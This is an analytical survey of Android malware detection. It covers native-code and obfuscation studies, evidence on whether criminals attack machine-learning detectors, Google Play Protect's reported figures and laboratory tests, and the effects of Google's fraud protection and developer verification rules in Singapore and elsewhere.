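Code that an app loads at run time is hard to count from the app's files, because the files don't contain it. In *The Dark Side of Native Code on Android*, Ruggia, Possemato and colleagues studied it indirectly through native code, which programmers write in languages such as C++ and which most Android analysis tools handle badly. They compared 97,829 malicious apps from 2010 to 2021 with 15,647 popular apps from Google Play, all containing native code. In the harmless apps, the non-native code could reach 91% of the native functions. In malware, this share fell from 81% in 2012–2013 to 21% in 2020–2021. Most likely, the code that calls the remaining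 functions appears only when the app runs.

This is a large change, and it is consistent with Google's 2022 ranking, in which run-time loading came first. However, the study covers only apps with native code, and ordinary obfuscation can also cause an analysis tool to lose track of a function.

Most of this malware did not wait long to act. In the newest samples, 55% of the routes into native code began when the app or one of its screens started, and 44% began with a user action. In harmless apps, by contrast, 94% of the native functions that the tool could trace ran only after a user action. Even a short automatic session of dynamic analysis would therefore set off much of the malicious code. Some samples did wait for a particular event, such as the phone being plugged in to charge, when heavy activity is less likely to attract attention.

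Ruggia, Possemato and colleagues also trained a classifier on these patterns of native code use. It reached an F1 score of 0.97, though the difference in age between the malware and the harmless apps may have raised the score.

### Static features that survive obfuscation

If a quarter of Google Play apps are obfuscated, a static detector must handle obfuscation in harmless apps as well as in malware. Earlier studies disagreed about whether it can. Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues argue in *Light up that Droid!* (2025) that many of these studies tested only obfuscated malware, used a single obfuscation tool, or didn't examine how obfuscation affected the features.

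They took 4,749 harmless and 4,067 malicious apps with no sign of obfuscation and rebuilt them with three freely available tools, using one technique at a time. They then compared seven groups of static features before and after. The second column of the table gives the share of feature values that stayed the same. The third gives the overlap between a model's verdicts on the original apps and on their obfuscated versions. The last two columns show how well each group worked on unobfuscated apps.

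| Feature group | Values unchanged | Verdicts in agreement | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 98% | 97% | 87% | 16% |
| App components | 94% | 96% | 81% | 16% |
| API functions | 75% | 94% | 93% | 8% |
| Strings (text in the app's files) | 83% | 87% | 91% | 8% |
| Pairs of code instructions | 75% | 83% | 88% | 25% |
| Specialised features from earlier detectors | 72% | 54% | 77% | 14% |
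| File sizes and types | 91% | 20% | 27% | 20% |

Permissions survive obfuscation because Android has to read them. Calls to Android's API functions survive fairly well because renaming them would break the app. The amount a feature group changes can be a poor guide to the effect on the verdict. Obfuscation altered a quarter of the values for API functions, and that model's verdicts mostly stayed the same, but the model using file sizes and types became unreliable when only 9% of its values changed. The specialised features also did badly, although some of their designers had introduced them as resistant to obfuscation.

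Strings did well on average, but when a tool encrypted them, the overlap between verdicts dropped to about 18%. Molina-Coronado and colleagues therefore combined strings with permissions and API functions, and trained a standard model only on unobfuscated apps. Its detection rate fell from 92.0% on ordinary apps to 88.9% on obfuscated ones, and its false positive rate fell from 6.5% to 4.4%. Drebin's detection rate fell from 91.4% to 87.6%, which is close to what Demontis and colleagues had predicted.

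These figures somewhat overstate the detector's performance. Molina-Coronado and colleagues chose the three feature groups based partly on results from the same apps they used for the final test. They also left out packing and combinations of techniques, which a determined malware author would probably use. A false positive rate of 4.4% is also far too high for a scanner that covers a whole app store. The experiment does show that ordinary obfuscation, used alone, lowers a static detector's performance by only a few percentage points.

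### Whether criminals attack the models

The evasion methods described so far work against analysis in general, not only against learned detectors. It is disputed whether criminals also attack the models themselves, as researchers do.

Many laboratory attacks rely on gradients, which measure how much a model's score would move if each input changed slightly. An attacker who can calculate the gradient knows which change will help most. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that anyone does this outside research and found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI.

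Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for data from its working detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data. Among the rest, the researchers examined a small sample of evasive pages (the website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100) and found decades-old tricks.

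Their explanation is that attackers pick whichever working method takes the least money and effort, and that a working defence is seldom a single model that anyone can query at will. At Facebook, for example, spam has to get past several layers that mix learned models with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including repeated probing, and the sender gets no immediate verdict. Time also matters. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending learned models that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

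People who build such systems in industry seem to share this view. The idea for the paper came from a 2022 seminar that opened with a survey by Kathrin Grosse, who had led the 2016 attack on neural malware detectors. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, published in 2023, reports that survey, which asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had encountered and attacks they worried about. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, practitioners apparently did not see the attacks in the research literature as a problem, and some industry guests at the seminar kept remarking that "real attackers guess". A second survey by Grosse's group, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), questioned 271 practitioners and concluded that research often gives the attacker more information than a real one would have. Neither survey was specifically about Android malware,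 and practitioners can only report attacks they noticed.

*Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS* (Berger, Dvir and Hajaj, 2022) cites a report in which the security company Deep Instinct says that criminals are investing in attacks on AI and building them into their wider methods. Deep Instinct sells protection, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Published cases are also less convincing than their number suggests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed examples of supposedly real attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them, without malice, to show that they were possible.

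More recent papers focus less on attackers who use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that an attacker might not calculate gradients, and points out that they could instead try random changes and keep whichever works best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection, still finds no concrete evidence that real attacks use gradients. It considers simple changes, made without knowledge of the model, the most practical threat. Both papers allow for an attacker who guesses. This is the case that matters for Android, because randomly adding ordinary code fooled research detectors more than half the time in tests by McFadden and colleagues.

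Some Android criminals make little effort to avoid detection. Ruggia, Possemato and colleagues found that 46% of the native code files in their malware occurred in more than one malicious app. Malicious files stayed in use unchanged for a median of four years, although changing a single byte would have defeated the simplest kind of signature. One file that 32 antivirus engines recognise turned up in 54 apps between 2011 and 2021. Criminals who don't make even that small change are unlikely to be optimising their apps against a neural network, and they may not need to. When the same researchers put well-known attack code into the native part of test apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, half the apps went undetected and a single engine flagged each of the others.

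### What a successful attack would leave behind

Like the long-run collections, this evidence is limited because most of it comes from malware that somebody caught. Ruggia, Nisi and colleagues kept an app only if at least five antivirus engines flagged it, and the native code study used the same threshold.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 malicious apps are disguised to evade learned detectors, that the disguise works for 80 of them, and that scanners catch everything else. The collection then contains 920 apps, of which 20 are disguised. A researcher would put the disguise's prevalence at about 2%, when the true figure is 10%. A more effective disguise would appear even rarer. The phishing study has a milder version of the same problem, because it looked at pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A page that the detector accepted with high confidence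 would not have been among the 9,000.

In a set of 223,170 apps from the wild, Meng's detector identified 4,583 malicious ones, about 2%, that most antivirus tools had missed. It is unclear from this count why the tools missed them, since the apps could have been new, packed or rare. Ruggia, Possemato and colleagues also noticed that recent malware in AndroZoo gets fewer detections on average than older malware, even with updated scans, which is consistent with either better evasion or slower labelling.

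A lack of evidence is no reason to assume that these attacks are common, and malware that evades detection at first may still be found later as scanners improve, victims complain, and analysts find related apps. The native code study used antivirus verdicts from at least a year after each app's first submission, so its collection could include malware that scanners initially missed. The apps whose verdicts changed in that time would be the best place to look for attacks on machine-learning detectors. If many of them contained ordinary code that never runs, like the code researchers add in the laboratory, criminals would probably be doing something similar.

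## Figures from deployed scanners and outside tests of them

Google sees far more malware than researchers do, because it reviews every app in its store and runs Google Play Protect on billions of phones. It publishes some of the results each year, but it decides what to count, and outsiders cannot check the totals. A few testing laboratories and universities have run their own tests of Play Protect.

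### How Google's defences developed

Google announced Bouncer, an automatic scanner for its store, in February 2012. Malware on phones was getting a lot of news coverage at the time, as Google's *Android Security Update* (2012) acknowledged. Google wanted to keep letting developers publish in the store without prior approval. *Android and Security* (Lockheimer, 2012) explained that Bouncer checked each uploaded app for known malware, compared it with apps analysed earlier, and ran it on Google's servers in a simulated phone. Bouncer also examined new developer accounts to keep repeat offenders out.

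Downloads of potentially malicious apps from the store fell by 40% between the first and second halves of 2011, when Bouncer was already running. Security companies reported more malicious apps over the same period. Lockheimer answered that the most important measurement is whether people install bad apps from the store, not how many exist.

In June 2012 two security researchers, Jon Oberheide and Charlie Miller, announced that they had found several ways past Bouncer. They had already given Google the details, according to Dark Reading's *Google Play exploits bypass malware checks*. Oberheide (2012) mentions in *Dissecting the Android Bouncer* that the pair had explored the scanner's test environment from inside. Alzaylaee, Yerima and Sezer (2019) note in *DL-Droid* that Bouncer ran each app for only five minutes and that simple methods were enough to evade it.

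Bouncer did not cover sideloaded apps. Android 4.2 added a scanner that did, but it worked badly at first. TechRadar's *Research shows Android 4.2 malware scanner has paltry detection rate* reports that Xuxian Jiang, who had helped compile the Malware Genome collection, tested the scanner on 1,260 malicious apps and it detected 193, or 15%. These were known samples, which are easier to detect than new malware.

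Google introduced Play Protect in 2017 as a service that keeps checking apps after installation, and machine learning is central to it. Kleidermacher and colleagues explain that a model scores how likely each app submitted to the store is to be abusive and, as in Drebin, flags those that score above a threshold. Google's models also analyse apps collected from outside the store using phones, web crawlers and virus databases.

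Until October 2023, Play Protect's check at installation looked for known malware, apps that a model on the phone flagged as suspicious, and apps that resembled earlier malware. Google (2023) then added real-time scanning of the code itself to detect new malicious apps. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, which was working with Google, described this as a response to sideloaded malware that can change its identifiable features to avoid detection. This is one of the few documented cases in which a deployed defence changed because attackers had adapted, although the account comes from the defenders.

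Google reports that AI assisted over 92% of its human reviews for harmful apps in 2024. In 2025 it added generative AI models to store review to help reviewers find complex malicious patterns faster. Google justifies its AI spending by saying that attackers use AI to change their tactics, but it gives no example. It also doesn't publish detection or false positive rates from before and after it added the models.

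### The yearly counts

The table combines three of Google's annual reports. The 2023 figures for apps and accounts are from Google's *How we fought bad apps and bad actors in 2023* (2024), and the last figure for that year is from heise online's *Google*, a German news report that compares the three years.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-violating apps kept off Google Play | 2.28 million | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
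| Developer accounts banned | 333,000 | 158,000 | 80,000 |
| New malicious apps that real-time scanning found outside Play | 5 million (scanning began in October) | 13 million | 27 million |

Google attributes the 2025 fall on Play to deterrence. It says that criminals are discouraged from trying because developers now have to verify their identity and pass mandatory checks before review. Google also presented the earlier increases as successes. It blocked 1.43 million apps and banned 173,000 accounts in 2022, according to its *How we fought bad apps and bad actors* (2023), and it credited the higher 2023 figures partly to better detection and review. In its 2024 report, Google wrote that AI had let it stop "more bad apps than ever". Under these explanations, neither a rise nor a fall could count as evidence against Google's defences.

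Deterrence is still a reasonable explanation for the fall in bans, because identity checks make banned accounts harder to replace. Bans fell by about half in each of the last two years. The number of blocked apps is more difficult to interpret, because it rose slightly in 2024 while bans halved.

Many of the blocked apps may not be malware. An app can violate store policy through an unnecessary permission or a broken link to its privacy policy, and the new checks let honest developers fix such mistakes before submitting. The number of apps that Google stopped from getting excessive access to personal data fell from 1.3 million in 2024 to 255,000 in 2025. If honest developers are making fewer mistakes, the total number of blocked apps would fall even if criminals submitted as many apps as before.

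### Displacement, better scanning or more variants

The bottom row of the table rises as the others fall, so criminals may have moved from the store to sideloading. Kleidermacher and colleagues write that stalkerware, which people use to spy on someone they know, had already made such a move, leaving Google Play after an early crackdown. Google found that over 95% of installations from major malware families that exploit permissions linked to financial fraud came through browsers, messaging apps and file managers. That figure shows where such malware came from in 2024, but not whether it used to be in the store.

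Displacement from Play also fits poorly with the sizes of the changes. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of apps blocked on Play fell by 0.6 million, while the number of new malicious apps found elsewhere rose by 14 million. Even if all 0.6 million had been malware and had reappeared outside the store, they would explain about 4% of the rise. Displacement could explain more only if the criminals who moved also began producing many more versions of each app.

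They could do this easily, because software can generate a slightly different APK for each download link or even each victim. Google says its real-time scanning targets such shape-changing malware. If each version counts as a new app, the 27 million could come from fairly few programs and criminal groups, and the count could have doubled because the same groups automated more of their work. Google doesn't explain in its 2024 or 2025 report how different two files must be to count separately, or whether an app counts twice if its developer resubmits it to the store after rejection.

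More scanning would also raise the count. Play Protect scanned over 200 billion apps a day in 2024 and over 350 billion in 2025, mostly repeat checks of the same installed apps. With up to 4 billion Android devices in use, 350 billion scans come to about 90 per device per day, roughly what a daily check of every app on a phone would produce. The scan total is therefore a poor guide to how many unfamiliar apps Google examined. A better model could also have found more malware among the same number of apps.

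The 2023 figure is not a reliable basis for extending the trend backwards. Real-time scanning ran for less than eleven weeks that year, so 5 million apps would be equivalent to about 24 million a year, which would make the 13 million of 2024 a steep fall. The 2023 figure is also hard to reconcile with one from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, which put the total since the launch at just over 515,000 when it announced a pilot scheme with Google. The two figures must cover different periods or count different things.

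More variants and better scanning seem the most likely explanations for most of the rise outside the store, since either could add millions of detections without any new criminals. Google could settle much of the question by publishing how many malware families it found and how many apps it examined.

### Why a count of catches cannot give a miss rate

If *N* malicious apps are in circulation and a scanner has detection rate *D*, then

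caught = *D* × *N*

missed = (1 − *D*) × *N*

Google publishes only the first of these. A good scanner facing a little malware can catch the same number as a poor one facing a lot. All three invented cases below give exactly the 13 million and 27 million that Google reported.

| Invented case | In circulation, 2024 → 2025 | Detection rate, 2024 → 2025 | Missed, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scanner, more malware | 14.4 → 30 million | 90% → 90% | 1.4 → 3 million |
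| Better scanner, same malware | 30 → 30 million | 43% → 90% | 17 → 3 million |
| Worse scanner, far more malware | 14.4 → 45 million | 90% → 60% | 1.4 → 18 million |

The number of missed apps doubles in the first case, falls by more than 80% in the second and grows about twelvefold in the third.

A count of apps also ignores how many people installed each one. Heise online reports that in August 2025 researchers found 77 malicious apps in Google Play, with 19 million installations between them. That is only one app for every 23,000 that Google blocked that year. Installations matter more than the number of apps by the standard Lockheimer set in 2012, but Google's 2024 and 2025 reports give no total for installations of malware from the store.

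### Laboratory tests of Play Protect

To estimate a miss rate, someone has to give the scanner apps already known to be malicious and count the failures. AV-TEST, a German testing company, has done this with Play Protect since 2017 and awards up to 6 points for protection. AV-TEST's *Google Play Protect* lists the results:

| Date of test | Protection score |
|---|---|
| September 2017 to November 2021 | 0 in every test |
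| January 2022 | 2 |
| January 2023 | 3.5 |
| September 2023 | 4 |
| November 2023 | 5.5 |
| January 2024 to May 2026 | 5.5 or 6 |

Play Protect can score 0 and still catch some malware. In one of those early tests, with almost 6,700 malicious apps, it detected 37% of the malware less than a day old and 33% of the older malware, and raised 30 false alarms, according to TechRadar's *Google Play Protect performs miserably in Android protection tests*. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, tested security products on Android 9 against 3,601 recent malicious apps, and Play Protect was the only one it did not approve, as iTnews' *Google Play Protect flunks Android anti-malware test* reports.

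*Detecting Android Malware* (2024) reports that by May 2023 Play Protect was detecting 91.3% of AV-TEST's malware, compared with 97.3% for the industry. Its score jumped between September and November 2023, and real-time scanning launched in October. The timing suggests the new scanning helped, but the score had already risen from 0 to 4 before the launch.

The table shows more recent results from three tests. *Endurance test security apps for 4 billion Android devices* (Selinger, 2026) and *Android security apps in an endurance test* (Selinger, 2026) describe the first two, both six-month series by AV-TEST. The third is from *Mobile Security Review 2026* (AV-Comparatives, 2026).

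| Test | Malicious apps | Detection rate of Play Protect | False alarms | Rank for detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-TEST, July to December 2025 | Over 18,000 | 99.6% (new), 99.7% (older) | None in nearly 11,000 apps | Last of 11 |
| AV-TEST, first half of 2026 | Nearly 17,500 | 99.6% and 99.8% | Several in nearly 10,000 apps | Last of 11 |
| AV-Comparatives, May 2026 | 3,156 | 98.9% | 8 in 500 apps | Last of 9 |

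Play Protect went from missing most of the malware in these tests to missing about 1% or less. Its low rank reflects a small difference in detection, because the other products were nearly perfect. In AV-TEST's latest series, Play Protect missed roughly 50 of 17,500 apps. In September 2026 it again scored 5.5 for protection, and one of the other 13 products scored lower, according to AV-TEST's *The best antivirussoftware for Android* (2026).

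False alarm rates vary more between tests. Eight false alarms in 500 harmless apps is a rate of 1.6%, but with so few apps the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 3%. AV-TEST's much larger samples point to a far lower rate, so the result evidently depends heavily on which harmless apps are tested. If 1.6% were typical and one app in a thousand were malicious, only about 6% of Play Protect's alarms would be for malicious apps.

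### How the laboratories choose their malware

AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Android* describes two sets of malware, one of apps that AV-TEST first detected within the previous 24 hours and one of malware that has been circulating for up to four weeks. AV-Comparatives collected its samples in the few weeks before the test, then removed apps that shared a signing certificate or internal code. Removing them keeps one campaign with many samples from dominating the result, and may partly explain why Play Protect did slightly worse in this test.

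Both laboratories therefore test new malware, where "new" means recently identified by the laboratory itself. The samples cannot include an app that no one has yet recognised as malicious. Six of the eleven products in AV-TEST's 2026 series detected every malicious app, which suggests that the set contained few apps that the industry finds hard to detect.

The 99.6% figure is therefore probably an upper estimate of Play Protect's detection rate for malware in general. If that rate applied to the new malicious apps outside Google Play in 2025, 27 million catches would imply about 108,000 misses. The real number could be much larger, because apps that evade Play Protect are also more likely to have gone undetected by the laboratory.

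These results look far better than those of the research detectors that McFadden and colleagues tested, but the comparison is unfair because Play Protect gets constant updates and can combine several methods. None of the product tests includes the kind of evasion attack that laboratories run on research detectors, so they don't measure how often such attacks succeed against Play Protect.

MRG Effitas' *Android 360° Assessment Programme Q2 2026* (2026) comes closest, with five specially built apps that add message-stealing code to legitimate apps. The testers didn't try to hide that code, and they switched Play Protect off to measure other products alone. The main test used only 150 malicious apps, often several from one family, so a product that misses one family can lose many points at once. Every product passed the false alarm test, but it used only five harmless apps. A scanner with a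 false positive rate of 1.6% would pass it 92% of the time.

The laboratories have commercial ties to the companies they test. MRG Effitas gives vendors feedback during its programme and lets them dispute results, and Avast commissioned the AV-Comparatives test of its own app. Antivirus vendors benefit if Google's free scanner, Play Protect, looks inadequate, but the laboratories' figures show it improving greatly.

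### Tests by academics

In *Security Apps under the Looking Glass*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2020) tested a much more mixed group of products. They chose 100 security apps from Google Play, 40 leading products and 60 picked at random from less prominent ones, and could run 86 of them on their test phone. The malware consisted of six samples that researchers had publicly disclosed between 2015 and 2019, so none was new.

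Only 32 of the 86 security apps detected all six samples once they were installed, and 30 detected none. The apps did worst on the 2019 sample, a banking trojan. Some of the apps were mainly cleaning tools with little or no malware scanning, which explains part of the failure. Well-known products such as Norton and Kaspersky detected all six. High scores in commercial tests therefore apply only to the products tested, and someone who picks an unfamiliar security app from the store may get almost no protection.

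*Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) tested Play Protect on 20 sideloaded parental-control apps, and Play Protect flagged 13. The apps are commercial products with public websites, so Google could easily have found them. Its failure to flag the other seven may reflect policy more than detection, because Google permits apps made only for parents to monitor children if they meet certain conditions. But the result shows how far a detection rate can fall below 99% when the sample includes apps that are only debatably harmful.

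Laboratory detection rates apply only when the scanner is on, and the same study found that 17 of the 20 apps told the user to turn Play Protect off. Fraudsters also talk victims into doing this over the phone, and Google now prevents users from turning it off during calls.

### How many phones are affected

None of these tests measures how often people encounter malware. Google's 2024 and 2025 reports do not give the share of phones with a malicious app installed. Kleidermacher and colleagues put the number affected by stalkerware at about 1.5 million a year, which would be around 0.04% of 4 billion devices, but stalkerware is only one category of malware, and victims often cannot report it safely. They also note that infection rates vary significantly between regions, and that it is unclear whether unrepresentative training data contributes.

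Google's figures also largely leave out mainland China, where Play Protect is usually unavailable. AV-Comparatives estimates that there are 1.83 billion active mobile devices there, about 71% of which, or some 1.3 billion, run Android. Most owners of these Android devices get their apps from stores other than Google Play. AV-Comparatives considers the risk of malware significantly higher in mainland China than in Europe or the United States.

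## What happened when the rules for installing apps changed

Play Protect's scanning and the research detectors both have to recognise malware, so a good enough disguise can defeat them. Since 2024 Google has added two defences that don't depend on recognising malware. Enhanced fraud protection blocks some sideloaded apps because of the permissions they request, and developer verification requires developers to prove who they are. Google introduced both on known dates, in a few countries first. These rollouts are natural experiments that let researchers compare fraud before and after each change, or in places with and without it.

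### Blocking by permission and source

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and Google announced on 7 February 2024 that the first trial of enhanced fraud protection would start within weeks. Play Protect blocks an app if the user got it through a web browser, messaging app or file manager and its manifest declares any of four permissions. These let an app read stored text messages, receive new ones, read notifications, or use Android's accessibility service, which helps disabled people use a phone and can read what is on the screen. According to the agency, fraudsters abuse these permissions to intercept one-time passwords and spy on the screen.

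The laboratory attacks on Drebin and its successors would not work against this rule, because adding ordinary code to an app doesn't remove the permissions it declares. Obfuscation doesn't help either, since it leaves the permissions readable. To avoid the rule, an attacker has to either stop requesting those permissions or distribute the app by another route.

The rule is also crude, because it treats an honest developer who offers a text-messaging app on a website the same way it treats a thief. Google calls the blocked apps "high-risk", but neither its figures nor those of the Singapore police show how many were malicious.

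After Singapore, Google brought the rule to Thailand and Brazil, and then to India. Its announcement of the Indian trial, *Launching enhanced fraud protection pilot in India*, reported nearly 900,000 blocked installations in Singapore. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* put the total at 1.6 million by December 2024, from attempts to install 25,000 different apps on 370,000 devices. In 2025 Google extended the rule to 185 markets and more than 2.8 billion devices, and blocked 266 million attempts to install 872,000 different apps.

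These figures count attempts, and one person can make several. In Singapore, affected devices averaged about four attempts each. If the same ratio held worldwide, the 266 million attempts came from roughly 60 million devices, or about 2% of those covered. The average app accounted for about 300 attempts in 2025, compared with 64 in the Singapore trial. The 872,000 apps may overlap with the 27 million that Google's real-time scanning counted in the same year.

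### Fraud in Singapore before and after

Singapore is the best place to look for an effect, because its trial came first and its police publish detailed fraud figures. The police count "malware-enabled scams" separately, though this category also includes malware on computers. The table compares the year before the trial with the year it began. The 2023 malware figures are calculated from the percentage changes the police reported.

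| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Malware-enabled scams | about 1,900 | 289 |
| Losses to malware-enabled scams | about S$34 million | S$129.1 million |
| All scams | 46,563 | 51,501 |
| Phishing scams | 5,938 | 8,552 |
| Scams impersonating government officials | 893 | 1,504 |
| Social media impersonation scams | 1,570 | 728 |
| Fake friend call scams | 6,859 | 4,179 |

The number of malware-enabled scams fell by 84.8%, while all other scams together rose by about 15%. Losses from malware-enabled scams rose because of a single victim, who lost about S$125 million in 2024 after running a malicious script on a laptop during a fake job interview. Without that case, losses fell by about 88%, to roughly S$4 million.

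A drop this large in the one category that the new rule targeted is encouraging, but the police attribute it largely to several measures by the government, banks and telecoms companies, and do not single out Google's rule. Google's real-time scanning started in October 2023. In November 2023 banks introduced Money Lock, which lets customers block online transfers from part of their savings. By the end of 2024 the major banks had also stopped using one-time passwords to log in customers who had a digital token, which removed one of the main reasons to steal text messages. Any of these could have reduced the number of cases, and yearly totals don't show whether the fall began before the trial.

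Other categories of scam, which the rule did not affect, also fell sharply. Social media impersonation scams dropped by more than half. Fake friend call scams dropped by 39%, which the police attribute to the arrest of three gangs in Malaysia. A few arrests can evidently lower a yearly total a great deal. If a handful of groups were behind most of the malware in 2023, their departure could also have sharply lowered the malware total.

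The number of blocked installations does not show how many frauds the rule prevented. Even if all 1,900 cases of 2023 would have recurred in 2024 and the rule alone stopped them, they would account for only about one in 200 of the devices on which it blocked an app. The other blocks must have involved harmless apps, malware that would not have led to a theft, or thefts that nobody would have reported. This is also a reason not to treat the worldwide figure of 266 million as a count of frauds prevented.

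Some fraudsters may have changed their methods. Phishing cases rose by about 2,600 in 2024, a larger change than the fall in malware cases. In 82% of all scams that year, the victims made the transfer themselves, usually because someone had deceived them, so the fraudster didn't need control of the phone. A year later, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, fraudsters were sending victims to official app stores for investment apps that displayed invented profits. These apps work without reading text messages, and the rule doesn't apply to apps from official stores. It is unclear from the police figures whether the same people committed the old and new frauds.

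### Simple malware moves into droppers

The clearest sign that criminals reacted comes from a report by the Dutch mobile security company ThreatFabric, summarised by The Hacker News (2025). Droppers had mainly delivered banking trojans, the most elaborate kind of financial malware. ThreatFabric reported that they were now also delivering basic spyware and apps that steal text messages, often disguised as government or banking apps in India and other parts of Asia.

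ThreatFabric attributes this to Google's trials. A text-message stealer that someone downloads from a website must declare permission to read messages, so the rule blocks it. A dropper can pass because it fetches the malicious part only after the user interacts with it (Paganini, 2025, *Android droppers evolved into versatile tools to spread malware*). ThreatFabric says criminals also want to protect their operations against future restrictions.

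The timing fits this explanation. The report came out about a year and a half after the Singapore trial began, and some of the countries it mentions had trials. *Android Droppers Evolve Beyond Banking Trojans to Spread SMS Stealers and Spyware*, a summary by Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), reports that criminals redesigned droppers to avoid requesting sensitive permissions, which is stronger evidence. Real-time scanning also gives criminals a reason to hide malicious code in a later stage, but avoiding those permissions is what one would expect from someone trying to get past this specific rule.

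This is still weak evidence that the rule pushed simple malware into droppers. The three summaries all rest on one report, so they do not confirm each other, and none of them gives the share of simple malware that arrived in droppers before or after the trials. Droppers were also not new. Gappusin, the family that Drebin detected poorly in 2014, worked in a similar way. Droppers could have spread to simple malware because they had become cheaper or easier to obtain. A stronger test would compare countries where the protection started on different dates. Google (2026) announced it for Malaysia, for example, only in April 2026. If simple malware there moved into droppers only after that, and after about the same interval as in Singapore or India, the rule would be the most likely cause.

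ThreatFabric sells mobile security, so it has an interest in reporting that criminals can get past Google's free protection. But it also called that protection "increasingly effective at stopping risky apps before they run", which doesn't help its sales. The mechanism it describes is also plausible.

If ThreatFabric is right, criminals adapted to a rule, and machine-learning detectors need not have played any part. The adaptation also makes attacks harder, because criminals have to build or buy a dropper and the victim has to take a further step, at which Play Protect can scan again. Once they get past the rule, the defence again depends on recognising malware, either in the dropper, which contains little of it, or in the part that arrives later.

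The dropper does not seem to have brought the trade in Singapore back to its former size. The Singapore Police Force gave no count of malware-enabled scams for 2025, but they were not among the ten most common types, so there were no more than 917. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) puts the limit for the first half of 2026 at 353, compared with an average of about 950 cases per half-year in 2023. The number could still have risen somewhat since 2024 without exceeding these limits. Malicious APKs still reach the country. In 2026, the Cyber Security Agency analysed two from a campaign that impersonated a local business and judged that they were probably rented malware with minor changes.

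### Developer verification

Google's second rule, developer verification, requires developers to prove their identity to Google and register each app. Otherwise, Android phones with Google's certification will no longer install the app in the normal way. Google argues that this stops criminals from using anonymity to cause harm repeatedly. It also wants to deal with apps that seem trustworthy at first and then change owner or behaviour, according to Gulf Times' *Google tightens Android app installs with new developer verification rules* (2026).

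The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, on certified devices with Android 7 or later. So far it covers only apps from seven participating stores, including Google Play and the Samsung and Xiaomi stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will extend the rule to all countries from January 2027. The expansion will start with the same seven stores and widen over several months to every source, including direct downloads.

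Verification could help against malware that comes in thousands of automatically generated variants, where blocking one achieves little. Under the new rule, each variant needs a registered developer behind it, and a ban on that developer could affect all of them at once. The criminal then needs another identity, which adds to the cost of every infection:

added cost per infected phone = cost of an identity / phones infected before the ban

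Suppose a usable identity costs an attacker $200 (an invented figure). If Google bans the developer after 10,000 infections, the rule has added two cents to the cost of each. If it does so after 20, the rule has added $10 to each, which may make a simple fraud unprofitable. The rule's effect therefore depends on both the price of an identity and the speed of the ban. Verification makes each detection more valuable, but somebody still has to recognise one of the developer's apps as malicious before Google can ban the developer.

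Criminals can borrow or buy identities, so it is uncertain how much an identity will cost them. This has already happened with phone numbers in Singapore, where the Singapore Police Force reports that scammers kept getting local SIM cards through shell companies and people who registered cards for them, even after the requirements became stricter. In 2025 the police cut off more than 105,000 scam-related mobile lines, over twice as many as the year before. They also made six arrests over the illegal sale of accounts for Singpass, the national digital identity system.

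The same report includes a more hopeful precedent. Meta now checks the government IDs of all Facebook advertisers in Singapore, and of some people who run pages there. Scam cases on Facebook were about 38% lower in July to September 2025 than a year earlier. The police credit the checks, but scams of all kinds fell by about 29% from the second half of 2024 to the second half of 2025, so the checks probably explain only part of the drop. Google also cites verification on Google Play, where account bans have fallen.

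### Exceptions for hobbyists and experienced users

Students and hobbyists can use a limited account without paying a fee or providing a government identity document. Google launched these accounts in August 2026 and raised the limit on devices that can receive each account's apps from 20 to 50. A fraud that has to reach thousands of phones would need many accounts. The limit would be less of an obstacle to someone who wants to infect a few chosen people's phones, though each device must be authorised, which might make a target suspicious.

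Users can also install an unregistered app through Google's "advanced flow". They turn on a setting in Android's developer options, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, enter their PIN, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. After that they can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

The wait is meant to interrupt fraudsters who keep a victim on the phone and dictate each step. It should work well against a scam that depends on an hour of panic, but less well against an investment fraud that has gone on for weeks. A day's delay would probably not have saved the victims described by the Singapore Police Force, who refused to believe they were being deceived despite repeated advice from relatives, their bank and the police.

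### The objections and Google's replies

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, objects on its web page *Your phone is about to stop being yours* that Google is changing the terms for phones people have already bought. Ordinary developers have to pay a fee, accept Google's terms, submit government identification and show evidence that they hold the signing key, the secret code that proves an app comes from them. The campaign says that F-Droid, a catalogue of thousands of free and open-source apps, has called the plan an "existential" threat. Volunteers make many of these apps, and a catalogue cannot survive if too many of them decline to register.

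The campaign also disputes the security benefit. It argues that Play Protect already scans apps whoever wrote them, and that an identity document does not make code safer. It also objects that malware authors can register, while dissidents and independent developers often can't. Its greatest worry is political, because it says Google has a record of removing apps when authoritarian governments ask, and that a central register would extend that power to apps outside Google's store.

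Google replies that developers can still distribute apps through other stores and their own websites, and that experienced users can still install any app they choose. It says registration takes less than ten minutes, and it has published a guide for apps in open-source catalogues. It also says registered apps already make up more than 99% of Android installations worldwide.

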